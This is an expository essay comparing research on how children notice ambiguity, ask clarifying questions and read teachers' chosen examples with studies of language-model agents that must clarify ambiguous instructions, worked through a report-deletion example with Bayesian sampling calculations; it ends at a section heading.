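# How children ask questions and learn from teachers' examples, and what this offers AI systems that must clarify instructions

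## What a clarifying question does, and how children's questions are studied

A clarifying question is one that a listener asks to find out what a speaker meant by an instruction. An example is "Which cup, the big red one or the small one?" The need arises when an instruction could mean more than one thing. The listener can then guess, work out more from what the speaker said, or ask.

AI systems now face this choice constantly. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Many of these models work as agents, which edit files, write programs and send messages on a user's behalf. Developers can let an agent ask the user questions by giving it a tool for doing so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask, this tool is called "ask_user" and requires only the text of a question.

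An agent that can ask clarifying questions may not use them well. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that language models often settle on one interpretation of an unclear request and give a confident wrong answer. When the researchers only prompted models to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, describes agents that take "clean up" to mean deleting incomplete entries from a table and do so without asking.

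Children get unclear instructions too, and developmental psychologists have been measuring what they do about missing information since the 1960s.

### One instruction, three readings

Suppose that a user tells an agent, "Delete the old reports, such as these two," and names two finance reports from 2023. Three readings fit:

- the 4 finance reports of 2023
- all 10 reports of 2023
- all 20 reports from before 2025

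The readings are nested, with the 4 reports among the 10 and the 10 among the 20. So the two examples fit every reading, and the 4 finance reports should be deleted whichever one the user meant; only the other 16 are in doubt. If the agent wrongly picks the widest reading, it destroys reports that the user wanted. If it wrongly picks the narrowest, it leaves some unwanted reports, and the user can fix that with one more sentence.

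Handling this instruction properly takes five steps:

1. Notice that it has several readings.
2. Use what the speaker's choices already reveal. The user could have named any two old reports, and named two from finance.
3. Decide whether to ask or to act.
4. Choose the question.
5. Use the answer, then act or ask again.

Psychologists divide the process a little differently. *Question-asking in childhood* (Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues, 2018), a review of research from infancy to about age ten, distinguishes four components. Initiation is realizing that information is missing and needed. Formulation is working out what to ask for and putting it into words. Expression is deciding whether to voice the question, and to whom. Here the child weighs how much the answer matters against the social drawbacks of asking and the other ways of finding out. The fourth component is evaluating the response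 and following up. The components need not occur in that order. For example, a child with a friendly adult nearby may put less work into the wording because it is easy to ask a second question.

*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether language models can ask for the one fact missing from a reasoning problem. It cites a three-stage scheme by Zhang and Choi, in which the model detects the need to clarify, finds the right question, and responds to the new information. Neither scheme treats the second step in the list above as a separate stage. This makes sense for the child research, because a child who wonders why it rains has no instruction to examine for clues.

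### Bayes' rule and entropy

The agent's uncertainty about the reports can be put in numbers. Give each reading a probability before looking at some piece of evidence; this is its prior. With nothing to favor any of the three, each gets 1/3. The probability after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two. A reading's posterior is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of seeing this evidence if that reading were the right one:

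P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a reading (a hypothesis, in the formal models) and d is the evidence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the user complained this morning about a full disk, and that someone who wants all 20 reports gone is twice as likely to have complained as someone who means either of the narrower readings. The three products are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, and the posteriors are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The two named reports are also evidence, but how much they should shift the probabilities depends on how the agent thinks the user picked them.

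*A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) is a guide to this kind of inference for researchers who study children. These researchers usually use the rule to describe an ideal learner, who draws exactly the conclusions that the evidence supports. Psychologists can then check whether children's behavior comes close to that ideal, though a match does not show that children are multiplying probabilities.

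Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. For n equally likely readings, entropy is log₂ n, so two readings give 1 bit and three give 1.58. After the complaint about the disk, it is 1.5 bits, barely lower than before. If the user then says "only the finance ones", it falls to zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a guessing game. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) gives the example of 15 equally likely animals, where the initial uncertainty is 3.91 bits. If 5 of them can fly and the answer to "Can this animal fly?" is yes, 2.32 bits remain. The average drop in uncertainty, weighted by how likely each answer is, is the question's expected information gain, a common measure of a question's quality.

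Entropy leaves out the stakes. The three readings carry 1.58 bits whether the user wants the reports deleted or printed.

### How psychologists study children's questions

Much of the evidence on how schoolchildren choose questions comes from the game Twenty Questions. In a typical version, by Ruggeri and Feufel, seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults saw 20 cards on a screen, each with the name of an animal or a profession. The computer picked one card, and only the experimenter could see which. Players asked yes-or-no questions, and the experimenter crossed out the cards that each answer excluded. Everyone began with 60 points, lost 1 point per question and gained 5 for finding the card.

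A player who can split the remaining cards in half every time needs four or five questions. Researchers call a question such as "Does it have four legs?" constraint-seeking because it is about a feature that several possibilities share. They call "Is it the dog?" hypothesis-scanning because it tests one possibility, and a "no" removes only that one.

In Twenty Questions, the experimenter knows every possibility and can calculate how informative each question was. This also makes the game artificial, since children outside the laboratory rarely see all the possibilities laid out for them. Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis (2025), in *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, point out that a child who wants to know what is inside a wrapped present could ask anything, including "What is two plus two?" Their task is less restrictive than Twenty Questions. The player sees three partly hidden monsters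 and may ask one question about their heads and legs, in any form that has a one-word answer.

AI researchers use such games to test and improve language models. *Re-Search* (2026) replaces the hidden object with a research idea, so the model has to come up with the candidates itself.

In another method, which is much closer to the deletion example, a child hears a message that fits several objects or places and has to act on it, ask, or say that it is unclear. *Can children resist making interpretations when uncertain?* (Beck, Robinson and Freeth, 2007) reviews several of these instruction games. In one, children followed ambiguous instructions for building a model. In another, a doll told her friends where she was going swimming, but her description fitted two places. The child could ask a shopkeeper who had seen which way she went. Researchers note what the children say and do, as well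 as their pauses, puzzled looks and glances at the speaker. These signs do not always agree with what the children say.

The child can also be the one who gives the description. *Do You Know What I Know?* cites an experiment by Deutsch and Pechmann in which half of the six-year-olds gave an ambiguous description on their first attempt. For example, a child might say "the red one" when several objects were red.

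A third kind of study doesn't require anyone to ask questions. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of colored pipes with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. For some children, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. For others, she broke off right after the squeak, set off the squeaker as if by accident, or showed nothing. The researchers then filmed each child playing alone with the toy.

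Children who had received the full lesson found on average 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that the children sensibly inferred that if an adult who knows the toy shows only the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to show. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a newer study with a four-function toy, found that teaching narrowed children's play only when the adult had also demonstrated the function. That fits the explanation, because a demonstration lets the child interpret the adult's choice of what to show. In the deletion example, the toy studies bear on step 2, working out what the speaker's examples reveal before asking about it.

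The last method is to record what children ask at home. The largest body of such work is Michelle Chouinard's *Children's questions* (2007). She analyzed transcripts of four children aged one to five and diaries that 68 parents kept of their children's questions. She also studied 112 parent-child pairs visiting zoos. According to ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article for teachers, the transcripts held about 25,000 questions from more than 200 hours of recording, or one to three questions a minute. When the children got no informative answer, they kept asking, which suggests they wanted information, not just attention.

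Home recordings show which questions children care enough to ask. They rarely show whether a question was a good one, since nobody knows which possibilities the child had in mind. Ronfard and colleagues note that studies of how preschoolers formulate questions rely mostly on natural conversation, while studies of schoolchildren rely on Twenty Questions. When older children look more skilled, part of the difference may therefore come from the change of method.

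### Questions about the world and questions about what someone wants

Most of these studies concern questions about the world, such as which card the computer picked, what an animal eats, or why butter sinks into hot toast. A clarifying question is about another person's intention. Children ask both kinds, but in Chouinard's data, as ASCD describes them, requests such as "What did you say?" belong with practical requests for help and permission, separate from the information-seeking questions that make up about two-thirds of the total.

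*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a test in which a language model plays a user who has asked an ambiguous question. Under its instructions, the simulated user knows "exactly what you meant" and should judge whether the agent's answer fits that intention. A true answer can therefore fail if it addresses the other reading of the question.

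Children can answer some questions by experiment. The English educator Susan Isaacs preferred not to tell children why wet straw is hard to burn; teachers at her school gave them water, matches and straw so they could find out. An agent asked to clear out a folder of reports can't learn by experiment which ones the user wants removed. It can look for clues in old messages, but the user makes the final decision.

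The user may also not have an answer ready. Someone who typed "old reports" with the finance files in mind may never have thought about the 2023 sales reports, so a question would make them decide on the spot. In Twenty Questions, the answer is already on a card. Simulated users who know exactly what they meant also have their answers ready, so they are probably easier to deal with than real users.

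Three possible readings of an instruction and three possible animals in a guessing game both come to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. But children playing Twenty Questions know from the start that something is hidden, so the game cannot measure whether they would have noticed that information was missing. Ronfard and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the age trends they describe hold for all information-seeking questions, including clarifying ones, because there is too little research to check. Applying findings from guessing games to clarifying questions is therefore somewhat uncertain even for children, and the instruction games are the safer guide where they exist.

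### What "transfer" could mean

The claim that AI systems could take something over from children is really three claims, about goals, procedures and learning. The neuroscientist David Marr drew part of this distinction in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to AI. Marr's computational level concerns the problem that a system solves. His algorithmic level, in the words of *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), concerns the procedure by which the system "represents and solves a problem". (Marr also had a level for the physical machinery, neurons or chips, which matters little here.)

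The weakest claim is that children and AI systems share a goal. A child with 20 cards and an agent with 20 reports both want to remove uncertainty without asking too much, and the same score can grade their questions. But they may find those questions in different ways. A program could list every possible question about the reports and calculate the expected information gain of each. Liquin and colleagues found that children reuse earlier questions or build new ones from their parts, which takes much less computation. An AI system that did this would share a procedure with children, but it might not benefit, since a shortcut that suits a six-year-old's memory may be pointless for a machine.

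The remaining claim is about how the skill develops, which Marr's levels do not cover. Children practice for years with people who may or may not answer their questions. Li and colleagues instead trained a language model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. One reward depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, according to a fixed reference model. Another depended on whether the model asked when the request was ambiguous and answered when it was clear. This second reward required a label on every request in the training data, which a two-year-old does not get for the requests they hear.

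## Noticing that an instruction has more than one reading

An agent told to "delete the old reports" can ask which ones only if it has noticed that the words fit several sets of reports. Children often show signs of noticing an ambiguity but guess anyway. A child may pause, look from one object to the other, then pick one and insist that she knows which one the speaker meant. Language models show a superficially similar pattern. Many will label a question ambiguous when told to judge it, yet answer the same question without mentioning the ambiguity when a user asks it.

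### Children who hesitate and then guess

In a typical experiment, a child sees pictures of a strawberry and a tomato. The experimenter covers one so that only a small patch of red shows. Children under about seven usually claim to know which picture it is. Beck and colleagues' review reports that they keep claiming this even after wrong guesses and when caution earns a reward. Young children also tend to call ambiguous messages "good" or "clear", and they blame the listener when a misunderstanding follows.

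Their behavior suggests that they have noticed something, though. In the model-building game, which Flavell and colleagues ran in 1981, five- and six-year-olds paused and looked puzzled at the ambiguous instructions, but they still tended to say they knew what to do, and they avoided asking. In a 1996 study by Plumert, five-year-olds searching a dolls' house for toys took longer to start when a clue fitted two hiding places.

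In *The Development of Preschoolers’ Appreciation of Communicative Ambiguity*, Nilsen and Graham (2012) tested the same 34 children every six months from age four to five. An experimenter hid a sticker under one of two objects, such as a small red cup and a small blue cup. A dog puppet then gave a clue to a second adult, who had not seen where the sticker was hidden. "It's under the red cup" was clear, but "It's under the small cup" fitted both cups. The child pointed to where the second adult would think the sticker was, then said whether the clue was good or "tricky". A camera recorded the child's eye movements.

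After a clear clue, children spent 27% of their looking time on the object without the sticker. After an ambiguous clue they spent 47%, close to an even split, and this hardly changed between four and five. Their verbal judgments developed later. Four-year-olds who did not know where the sticker was called 47% of ambiguous clues tricky, but also 35% of clear ones, a difference that could be chance. At five, the figures were 78% and 26%. (These judgments come from the 24 children who reliably understood the word "tricky".)

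Younger children may understand ambiguity well enough to act on it and only have trouble calling a clue tricky, which takes words and some reflection. Beck and colleagues tested this idea with 31 children aged five to six and 21 aged seven to eight. The experimenter hid a toy in one of three envelopes and read out a clue, such as a color, which fitted either one envelope or two. In the "delay game", the child could move a doll to an envelope immediately or to a slip of paper to wait for the next clue. The next clue always came, but a doll that had gone to an envelope had to stay there. In the "know game", the child heard the same kind of clue and only had to say whether they really knew where the toy was.

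The researchers dropped seven children who seemed to say yes to everything, and counted how many of the rest got at least three of the four trials right:

| Age | Delay game | Know game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 44% | 48% |
| 7 to 8 | 95% | 60% |

The older children found it much easier to wait than to judge their own knowledge. The younger ones were not helped by a game they could play without talking. They also did not learn from losing. Of the children who moved the doll too early on the first ambiguous trial, and so missed the toy, all but one did the same on the second.

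A second experiment removed the choice between acting and waiting. Eighty children, just under six years old on average, looked at sheets of four similar pictures, such as four boys with balloons, and had to find the one that matched a covered picture. For 39 of the children, the experimenter slid the cover off over about six seconds, and the child stamped the matching picture as soon as they knew which it was. The other 41 saw the picture half covered and said whether they really knew which it was. Of the children who stamped, 87% got at least five of six trials right, compared with 39% of those who said whether they knew. When the first half of the picture was enough to identify it, the stampers responded before the halfway point on 85% of trials, so they were not just waiting to see the whole picture.

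### Four-year-olds who ask

Young children look much more capable in other experiments. Revelle and colleagues (1985) found that four-year-olds generally asked for clarification before acting on an ambiguous request. Three-year-olds did not have the words to ask, but they reacted sensibly when a request was unintelligible or impossible.

In *How do 3- and 5-year-olds respond to under- and over-informative utterances?*, Morisseau, Davies and Matthews (2013) describe that study and report their own, with 30 three-year-olds and 30 five-year-olds in Lyon. The children moved pictures around a wooden grid on an adult's instructions. On four trials the instruction fitted two pictures, such as "Find the orange" when there were two oranges. If the child asked, the adult added the missing detail.

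Five-year-olds sought clarification on an average of 2.4 of the four ambiguous trials, and three-year-olds on 1.1. Neither group ever did so when the instruction was clear. Most requests were verbal, but the researchers also counted it as a request when a child picked up nothing and stared at the adult until she said more. When five-year-olds did not ask on an ambiguous trial, they were slower than usual to pick up a picture. Three-year-olds who did not ask were no slower, and Morisseau and colleagues conclude that they had probably not noticed the second picture.

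The results from Lyon and from Beck's laboratory are similar on ambiguous trials. The five-year-olds in Lyon asked on 60% of these trials, and the younger children in the delay game waited on 60%. The results differ more on clear trials, where the children in the delay game still waited about a quarter of the time.

The tasks also make different demands. In the grid game, a person sitting beside the child wants something, and "Which one?" is an ordinary reply that gets an immediate answer. In the delay game, the child has to compare two moves for a doll under rules learned a minute earlier. In some older games, children could ask someone, but asking ended the trial, so it never helped them find anything. In Nilsen and Graham's task, the child has to consider what somebody else will understand. So it makes little sense to name one age at which children "understand ambiguity". They seem to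 handle it earliest when they have to act on a request from someone who is there to answer, and later when they have to judge a message or their own knowledge.

### Why young children go ahead

Acredolo and Horobin proposed one explanation in 1987, premature closure, in which the child stops looking after finding one thing that fits the message. An agent that did this would find the four finance reports from 2023, delete them and never consider the rest. The explanation fits the three-year-olds in Lyon who neither asked nor slowed down, but not five-year-olds, who do slow down. Five- and six-year-olds can also prepare for two outcomes at once. In another game, where a toy mouse could come out of either of two exits from a slide, they put a mat under both on 68% of trials.

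Perhaps, then, children see both possibilities but think the adult wants a guess, since people who give instructions usually expect the listener to act. Beck and colleagues reply that children with an urge to guess would have failed the stamping game. This isn't decisive, because the experimenter had told the children to stamp only once they knew, which may have overridden any impression that a guess was welcome. The know game is better evidence against this explanation. Nobody in that game invites a guess, yet the younger children said they knew on 62% of ambiguous trials.

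A third view, associated with Carpendale and Chandler, is that children under about seven don't grasp that two people can understand the same message differently. If so, they can't see what is wrong with an ambiguous message, even when they have looked at both objects. Beck and colleagues think their results best fit this kind of theory. But Nilsen and Graham's results with five-year-olds are hard to reconcile with it. Even when these children had seen where the sticker was, they called 67% of ambiguous clues tricky and only 26% of clear ones. To do that, they had to realize that someone who knew less could take the clue the other way. They had played the game at two earlier sessions and had only two objects to consider, so they might well have failed a harder version. Still, five-year-olds seem able to grasp the basic idea.

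Finally, children may have trouble choosing what to do about the ambiguity. Beck and colleagues emphasize this difficulty because children did well in the stamping game, where they had no strategy to choose, and badly in the delay game, where they had to choose one. But the two games came from separate experiments with different materials, so the comparison is only a rough one. This difficulty also does little to explain how children performed in the know game, where they had no strategy to choose either.

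Children struggle with ambiguous instructions for different reasons at different ages. Three-year-olds often seem to miss the second possible meaning. By five, most children register it in simple displays, but they can't reliably judge that the instruction is unclear or ask for clarification. Limited self-control may be part of the reason. Nilsen and Graham also gave the children games in which they had to suppress an obvious response, for example by saying "night" when shown a picture of the sun. Children's performance on these games at age four was related to how well they could explicitly identify ambiguous clues later.

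Beck and colleagues warn against taking success in the stamping game as evidence of a hidden understanding of ambiguity. A child who is watching for a match can ignore everything until it appears, without noticing that the half-covered picture fits two boys.

### Models that answer anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, ran a similar comparison on ten language models. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models answered the questions in one condition and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. Another model checked whether the answers included clarifying questions.

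Nine of the ten models labeled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, while GPT-4 labeled only 15%. But when the task was to answer the questions, the models rarely asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, in 4.9% of its replies to ambiguous questions, and seven models asked in fewer than 1%. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie think the passages signal that the question is answerable. They attribute the general lack of clarifying questions to training that rewards direct answers.

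These models can hardly be said to have known which questions were ambiguous, because they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its label barely distinguished the two. Real ambiguities that the annotators missed may explain some of the flagged clear questions, but not all of them, since GPT-4o flagged 65% of the questions that annotators had rewritten specifically to remove the ambiguity.

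To tell whether a listener has noticed an ambiguity, then, one needs to know how it responds to clear messages too:

| Study | Who | Response | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morisseau and colleagues | Age 5 | Sought clarification | 60% | 0% |
| Beck and colleagues | Age 5 to 6 | Waited for the next clue | 60% | 24% |
| Beck and colleagues | Age 5 to 6 | Said they did not know | 38% | 0% |
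| Nilsen and Graham | Age 5, sticker's place unknown | Called the clue tricky | 78% | 26% |
| Su and Cardie | GPT-4o | Called the question ambiguous | 80% | 62% |
| Su and Cardie | GPT-4o | Asked a clarifying question | 0.5% | 0% |

The table can't rank children against models, because a task with two oranges on a grid is far simpler than an open question about films. It does show that GPT-4o's 80% overstates how well it detects ambiguity. There is still a gap between detecting ambiguity and asking about it, but it is smaller than comparing 80% with 0.5% would suggest.

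All ten of these models are now old, but newer ones still tend to answer first. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AmbigQA and on ambiguous requests for database queries and charts. Without a hint that a request might be ambiguous, both models usually tried to answer in the first turn. On AmbigQA, they made between 0.8 and 0.9 wrong assumptions per conversation.

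The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. Its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its questions about things it had already asked or been told rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, studied agents that answer complicated questions by searching the web in several steps. Their 211 tasks contain 463 ambiguous points, a little over two per task. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 questions per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 0.81. Reminding them to watch for ambiguity raised these figures to 1.05 and 1.40. The questions were usually good, even from models that hardly ever asked. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task without the reminder, but about 95% of them were accurate.

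Tao and colleagues report a score for "ambiguity detection", but an agent gets credit only if it asks, so one that notices the ambiguity and guesses anyway counts as having missed it. Some evidence suggests that this happens. At some ambiguous points, agents searched repeatedly and then guessed without asking. They got past 52% of these points, compared with 57% when they guessed after little searching and 93% when they searched and then asked. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searching as a sign that the agent has often found several candidates. If so, it would be something like a child's pause before picking a cup, but an agent may also keep searching because it has found nothing useful.

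Coding agents can show more directly that they have come across a gap in an instruction. In *ClarEval*, the most common failure of agents given a single turn is to assume one reading without saying so. Another is to invent a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", and carry on.

How often an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 48 computer tasks to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. They removed part of each task's instructions or made it vague, and ran every model in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. Averaged across models, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. A low rate of asking therefore can't be attributed to the model alone, just as a child's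 silence depends partly on the game she is playing.

### What people ask about

Adults don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from a Minecraft-like building game. An architect, who could see the target structure, gave instructions to a builder, who placed the blocks.

Builders rarely asked what an ambiguous word such as "that" or "this" referred to. Instead, they asked about the task, such as which color the blocks should be or which way they should face. They also often placed the blocks first and then checked with "like that?" The language models in the study asked more about ambiguous references and less about uncertainty in the task, and they never used the "like that?" strategy.

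In one conversation, the architect told the builder to put a block on each side of "the previous one". The human builder picked the wrong block and had to redo the work. A model given the same conversation asked which block the architect meant.

This comparison is small, and its count of relevant questions covers only 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world. The human builders asked about none of them, and the best model asked about five. The models were open ones, some of them quite small, and they were told they must include a question if anything might be unclear. Even so, the comparison is useful evidence against tests that treat every unasked question as a failure. The builders could see the result of a guess and fix it, so asking first was often not worth the trouble.

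### Does the likeness go deeper than behavior?

Children and models both seem to have trouble with ambiguous instructions. Revelle's three-year-olds coped with impossible requests but not with ambiguous ones. Morisseau and colleagues note that 13-month-old infants look to the speaker more when they hear a new word with two new objects in view than with one. A new word makes it obvious that information is missing, whereas a familiar word like "orange" gives the child something to pick up right away.

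The agents in *AM-Bench* likewise asked more often when the goal of a task was missing than when it was ambiguous, by almost 19 percentage points. Tao and colleagues found that agents could often detect factual mistakes in a question more easily than descriptions that fitted several people or things, probably because a mistake conflicts with the search results. In all these cases, the listener is more likely to react to an obstacle than to several possible ways to proceed. The ambiguity in "Delete the old reports" is harder to notice because the agent can find something to delete under each of the three readings.

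Missing rules about what an agent may do are even harder to notice. When Huang and colleagues left the restrictions out of a task's instructions, agents finished 77.5% of runs but respected the restrictions in only 4.7%, and they seldom asked questions. It would be unfair to blame the agents for breaking unstated rules, but the result shows that little prompts an agent to ask when it can keep working without the missing information.

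A single reminder made most of the search agents ask much more often, so they already had the ability but were not using it by default. But five- and six-year-olds struggled even with more help than that. Experimenters showed them when to wait, let them see that their guesses were wrong and, in one study, gave them a "mystery man" doll to point to when they could not tell. Children that age did get better at a related task, judging whether they had enough evidence to be certain, after explicit training with feedback.

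Hesitation also helps a child more than a model. Beck and colleagues suggest that when children pause, a parent or teacher will often clear up the ambiguity. In Lyon, between a fifth and a third of the clarification requests were just long looks at the adult. Someone reading an agent's finished answer can't see it hesitate. Unless the agent states its uncertainty, the user may not learn of it until the reports are gone.

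Researchers can look for signals of ambiguity inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that such probes are highly accurate and that a few neurons carry most of the signal. In each model, some of the same neurons carried the signal in two different sets of questions. *FinInteract* (2026) found similar signals for ambiguous financial questions in four open models, including signals for the type of ambiguity. These signals were also present in versions that had not been trained to follow instructions.

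Like the camera that recorded children's eyes, these probes may pick up something that the listener doesn't say, but they may instead be responding to wording that happens to be common in ambiguous questions. *FinInteract* calls for controls on vocabulary and company names before drawing stronger conclusions from its result. Even a real signal may not affect the model's reply. Nilsen and Graham had some evidence that children's gaze was linked to their responses. Among children who knew where the sticker was and heard an ambiguous clue, those who looked longer at the other object were also more likely to point to it, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The equivalent test for a model would be to strengthen the signal artificially and see whether the model asks more questions.

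## Reading examples as chosen on purpose

The user who wrote "Delete the old reports, such as these two" could have named any two old reports, but picked two finance reports from 2023. That choice would be slightly odd if the user wanted to delete all 20 reports from before 2025, but obvious if they were thinking only of the four finance reports. So before asking anything, an agent can learn a good deal by considering how the user came to pick these examples.

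How much it can learn depends on what it assumes about the choice. The two reports might have come up by accident, the user might have taken them at random from the reports that should go, or the user might have picked them to convey the meaning. Psychologists have a formal model of each case and have tested how well these models describe infants, children and adults.

### Weak and strong sampling

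Weak sampling is the assumption that examples arise independently of the concept. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, illustrate it with a speaker who has the word "cat" in mind, picks an object in the room at random, such as a desk, and says whether it is a cat. The speaker was equally likely to pick the desk with any other word in mind, so the learner can only rule out concepts that the answer contradicts.

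In the deletion example, this would be a user who clicked on two reports at random and then confirmed that both were old and should be deleted. Both reports fit all three readings, so the probability of each reading stays at 1/3.

Under strong sampling, the examples come at random from inside the true concept. A user who means the four finance reports then picks any particular one of them with probability 1/4. A user who means all 20 reports picks that same one with probability only 1/20. For a reading h that covers |h| items, and n examples that all fit it, the likelihood is:

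P(d | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

If any example doesn't fit the reading, the likelihood is zero. Among readings that fit every example, the formula gives smaller ones a higher likelihood, which is called the size principle, and their advantage multiplies with each further example.

For the two finance reports, the likelihoods are 1/16, 1/100 and 1/400. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives posteriors of about 0.83 for the four finance reports, 0.13 for the ten reports of 2023 and 0.03 for all 20. Entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0.77, so the examples remove about half of the uncertainty. A single finance report would have brought the narrow reading to 0.63, and a third would bring it to 0.93. (The formula lets the same report come up twice. Excluding repeats changes 0.83 to 0.86.)

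These results depend on the priors and on which readings the agent considers. Someone who wanted only finance reports deleted would probably have written "finance", which is a reason to give that reading a lower prior. If its prior is 0.1 and the other two readings have priors of 0.45 each, strong sampling raises its probability to only 0.53. If the agent doesn't consider the finance reading, the same two examples give the reading "the ten reports of 2023" a posterior of 0.8.

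A learner who assumes strong sampling can also conclude too much from examples that are not independent. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee describe someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two bottles of the same lager, a similar lager and a pale ale, all Australian and all between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be good evidence that every beer has between 4% and 5%. But the second bottle of the same lager adds no information, and the other beers come from the same country and the same kind of bar, so a sensible drinker would not be shocked by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

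Navarro and colleagues therefore treat weak and strong sampling as two ends of a scale. In their model, each example comes from inside the concept with probability θ and is otherwise uninformative:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ) / |X| + θ / |h|

Here x is one example that fits h, and |X| is the number of items that could have come up. Suppose the folder holds 40 reports and θ is one half. The posteriors for the three readings are then 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, so even a fairly skeptical agent should lean toward the finance reports. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalized as if they mixed the two assumptions, but differed widely in how much weight they gave to each.

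### Teachers and learners who expect each other

A good teacher avoids examples that are true but suggest the wrong idea. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, consider how to teach "even numbers" with three examples. If the same number can come up more than once, a random draw is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a learner who saw the first list would probably think the concept was "the number 2". A learner who knows that the teacher avoids misleading examples can also draw conclusions from what the teacher avoided.

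Pedagogical sampling is the assumption that a knowledgeable, helpful teacher chose the examples to make the learner believe the right thing. Shafto and colleagues express it in two equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, a teacher who has h in mind prefers examples d that would lead the learner to believe h. The exponent α sets how strong this preference is. At zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h, and as α grows, the teacher comes to choose only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who expects such a teacher.

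Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, have the teacher choose examples with that learner in mind, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues stress that people need not go through these rounds in their heads. The equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people could also reach by a mental shortcut.

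They work through one round with a small game. There are six possible segments on a line, and the teacher marks two points, each as inside or outside the correct segment. For one of these segments, the teacher can choose among three pairs of marks. Two of the pairs also fit one other segment, while the third fits only the correct one. A learner who thinks the marks are random gives the correct segment a probability of 1/2, 1/2 or 1, depending on the pair. A teacher who chooses pairs in proportion to these probabilities picks the unambiguous pair half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A teacher choosing at random would pick each pair a third of the time.

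The same steps work for the reports:

1. Start with random picks. A user who means all ten reports of 2023 happens to pick two finance reports 16% of the time (4/10 × 4/10). For a user who means all 20, the figure is 4%. A user who means only the finance reports always picks two of them.
2. Work out what a learner would conclude from each kind of pair. Two finance reports give 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, as before. A pair from 2023 that includes a report from another department rules out the finance reading and gives the ten-report reading 0.8. A pair that includes a report from another year leaves only the widest reading.
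3. Let the user choose with this learner in mind. For someone who means the ten reports, 16 of the 100 possible pairs are all finance and earn a belief of 0.13 each, while the other 84 earn 0.8 each. The chance of picking two finance reports drops from 16% to 3%. For someone who means all 20, it drops from 4% to 0.2%.
4. Update the learner. The finance reading now gets 0.97, the ten-report reading 0.03 and the widest reading 0.002.

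Further rounds push the finance reading toward certainty.

| Assumption | 4 finance reports of 2023 | All 10 of 2023 | All 20 from before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half weak, half strong | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Strong sampling | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Pedagogical sampling, one round | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Pedagogical sampling can favor a reading broader than the narrowest on the list. If the user had named one finance report and one sales report from 2023, the ten-report reading would have had a probability of 0.8 under strong sampling and 0.95 after one round of pedagogical reasoning. A user who expects the agent to reason like this can convey "everything from 2023" with two well-chosen examples.

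### New words

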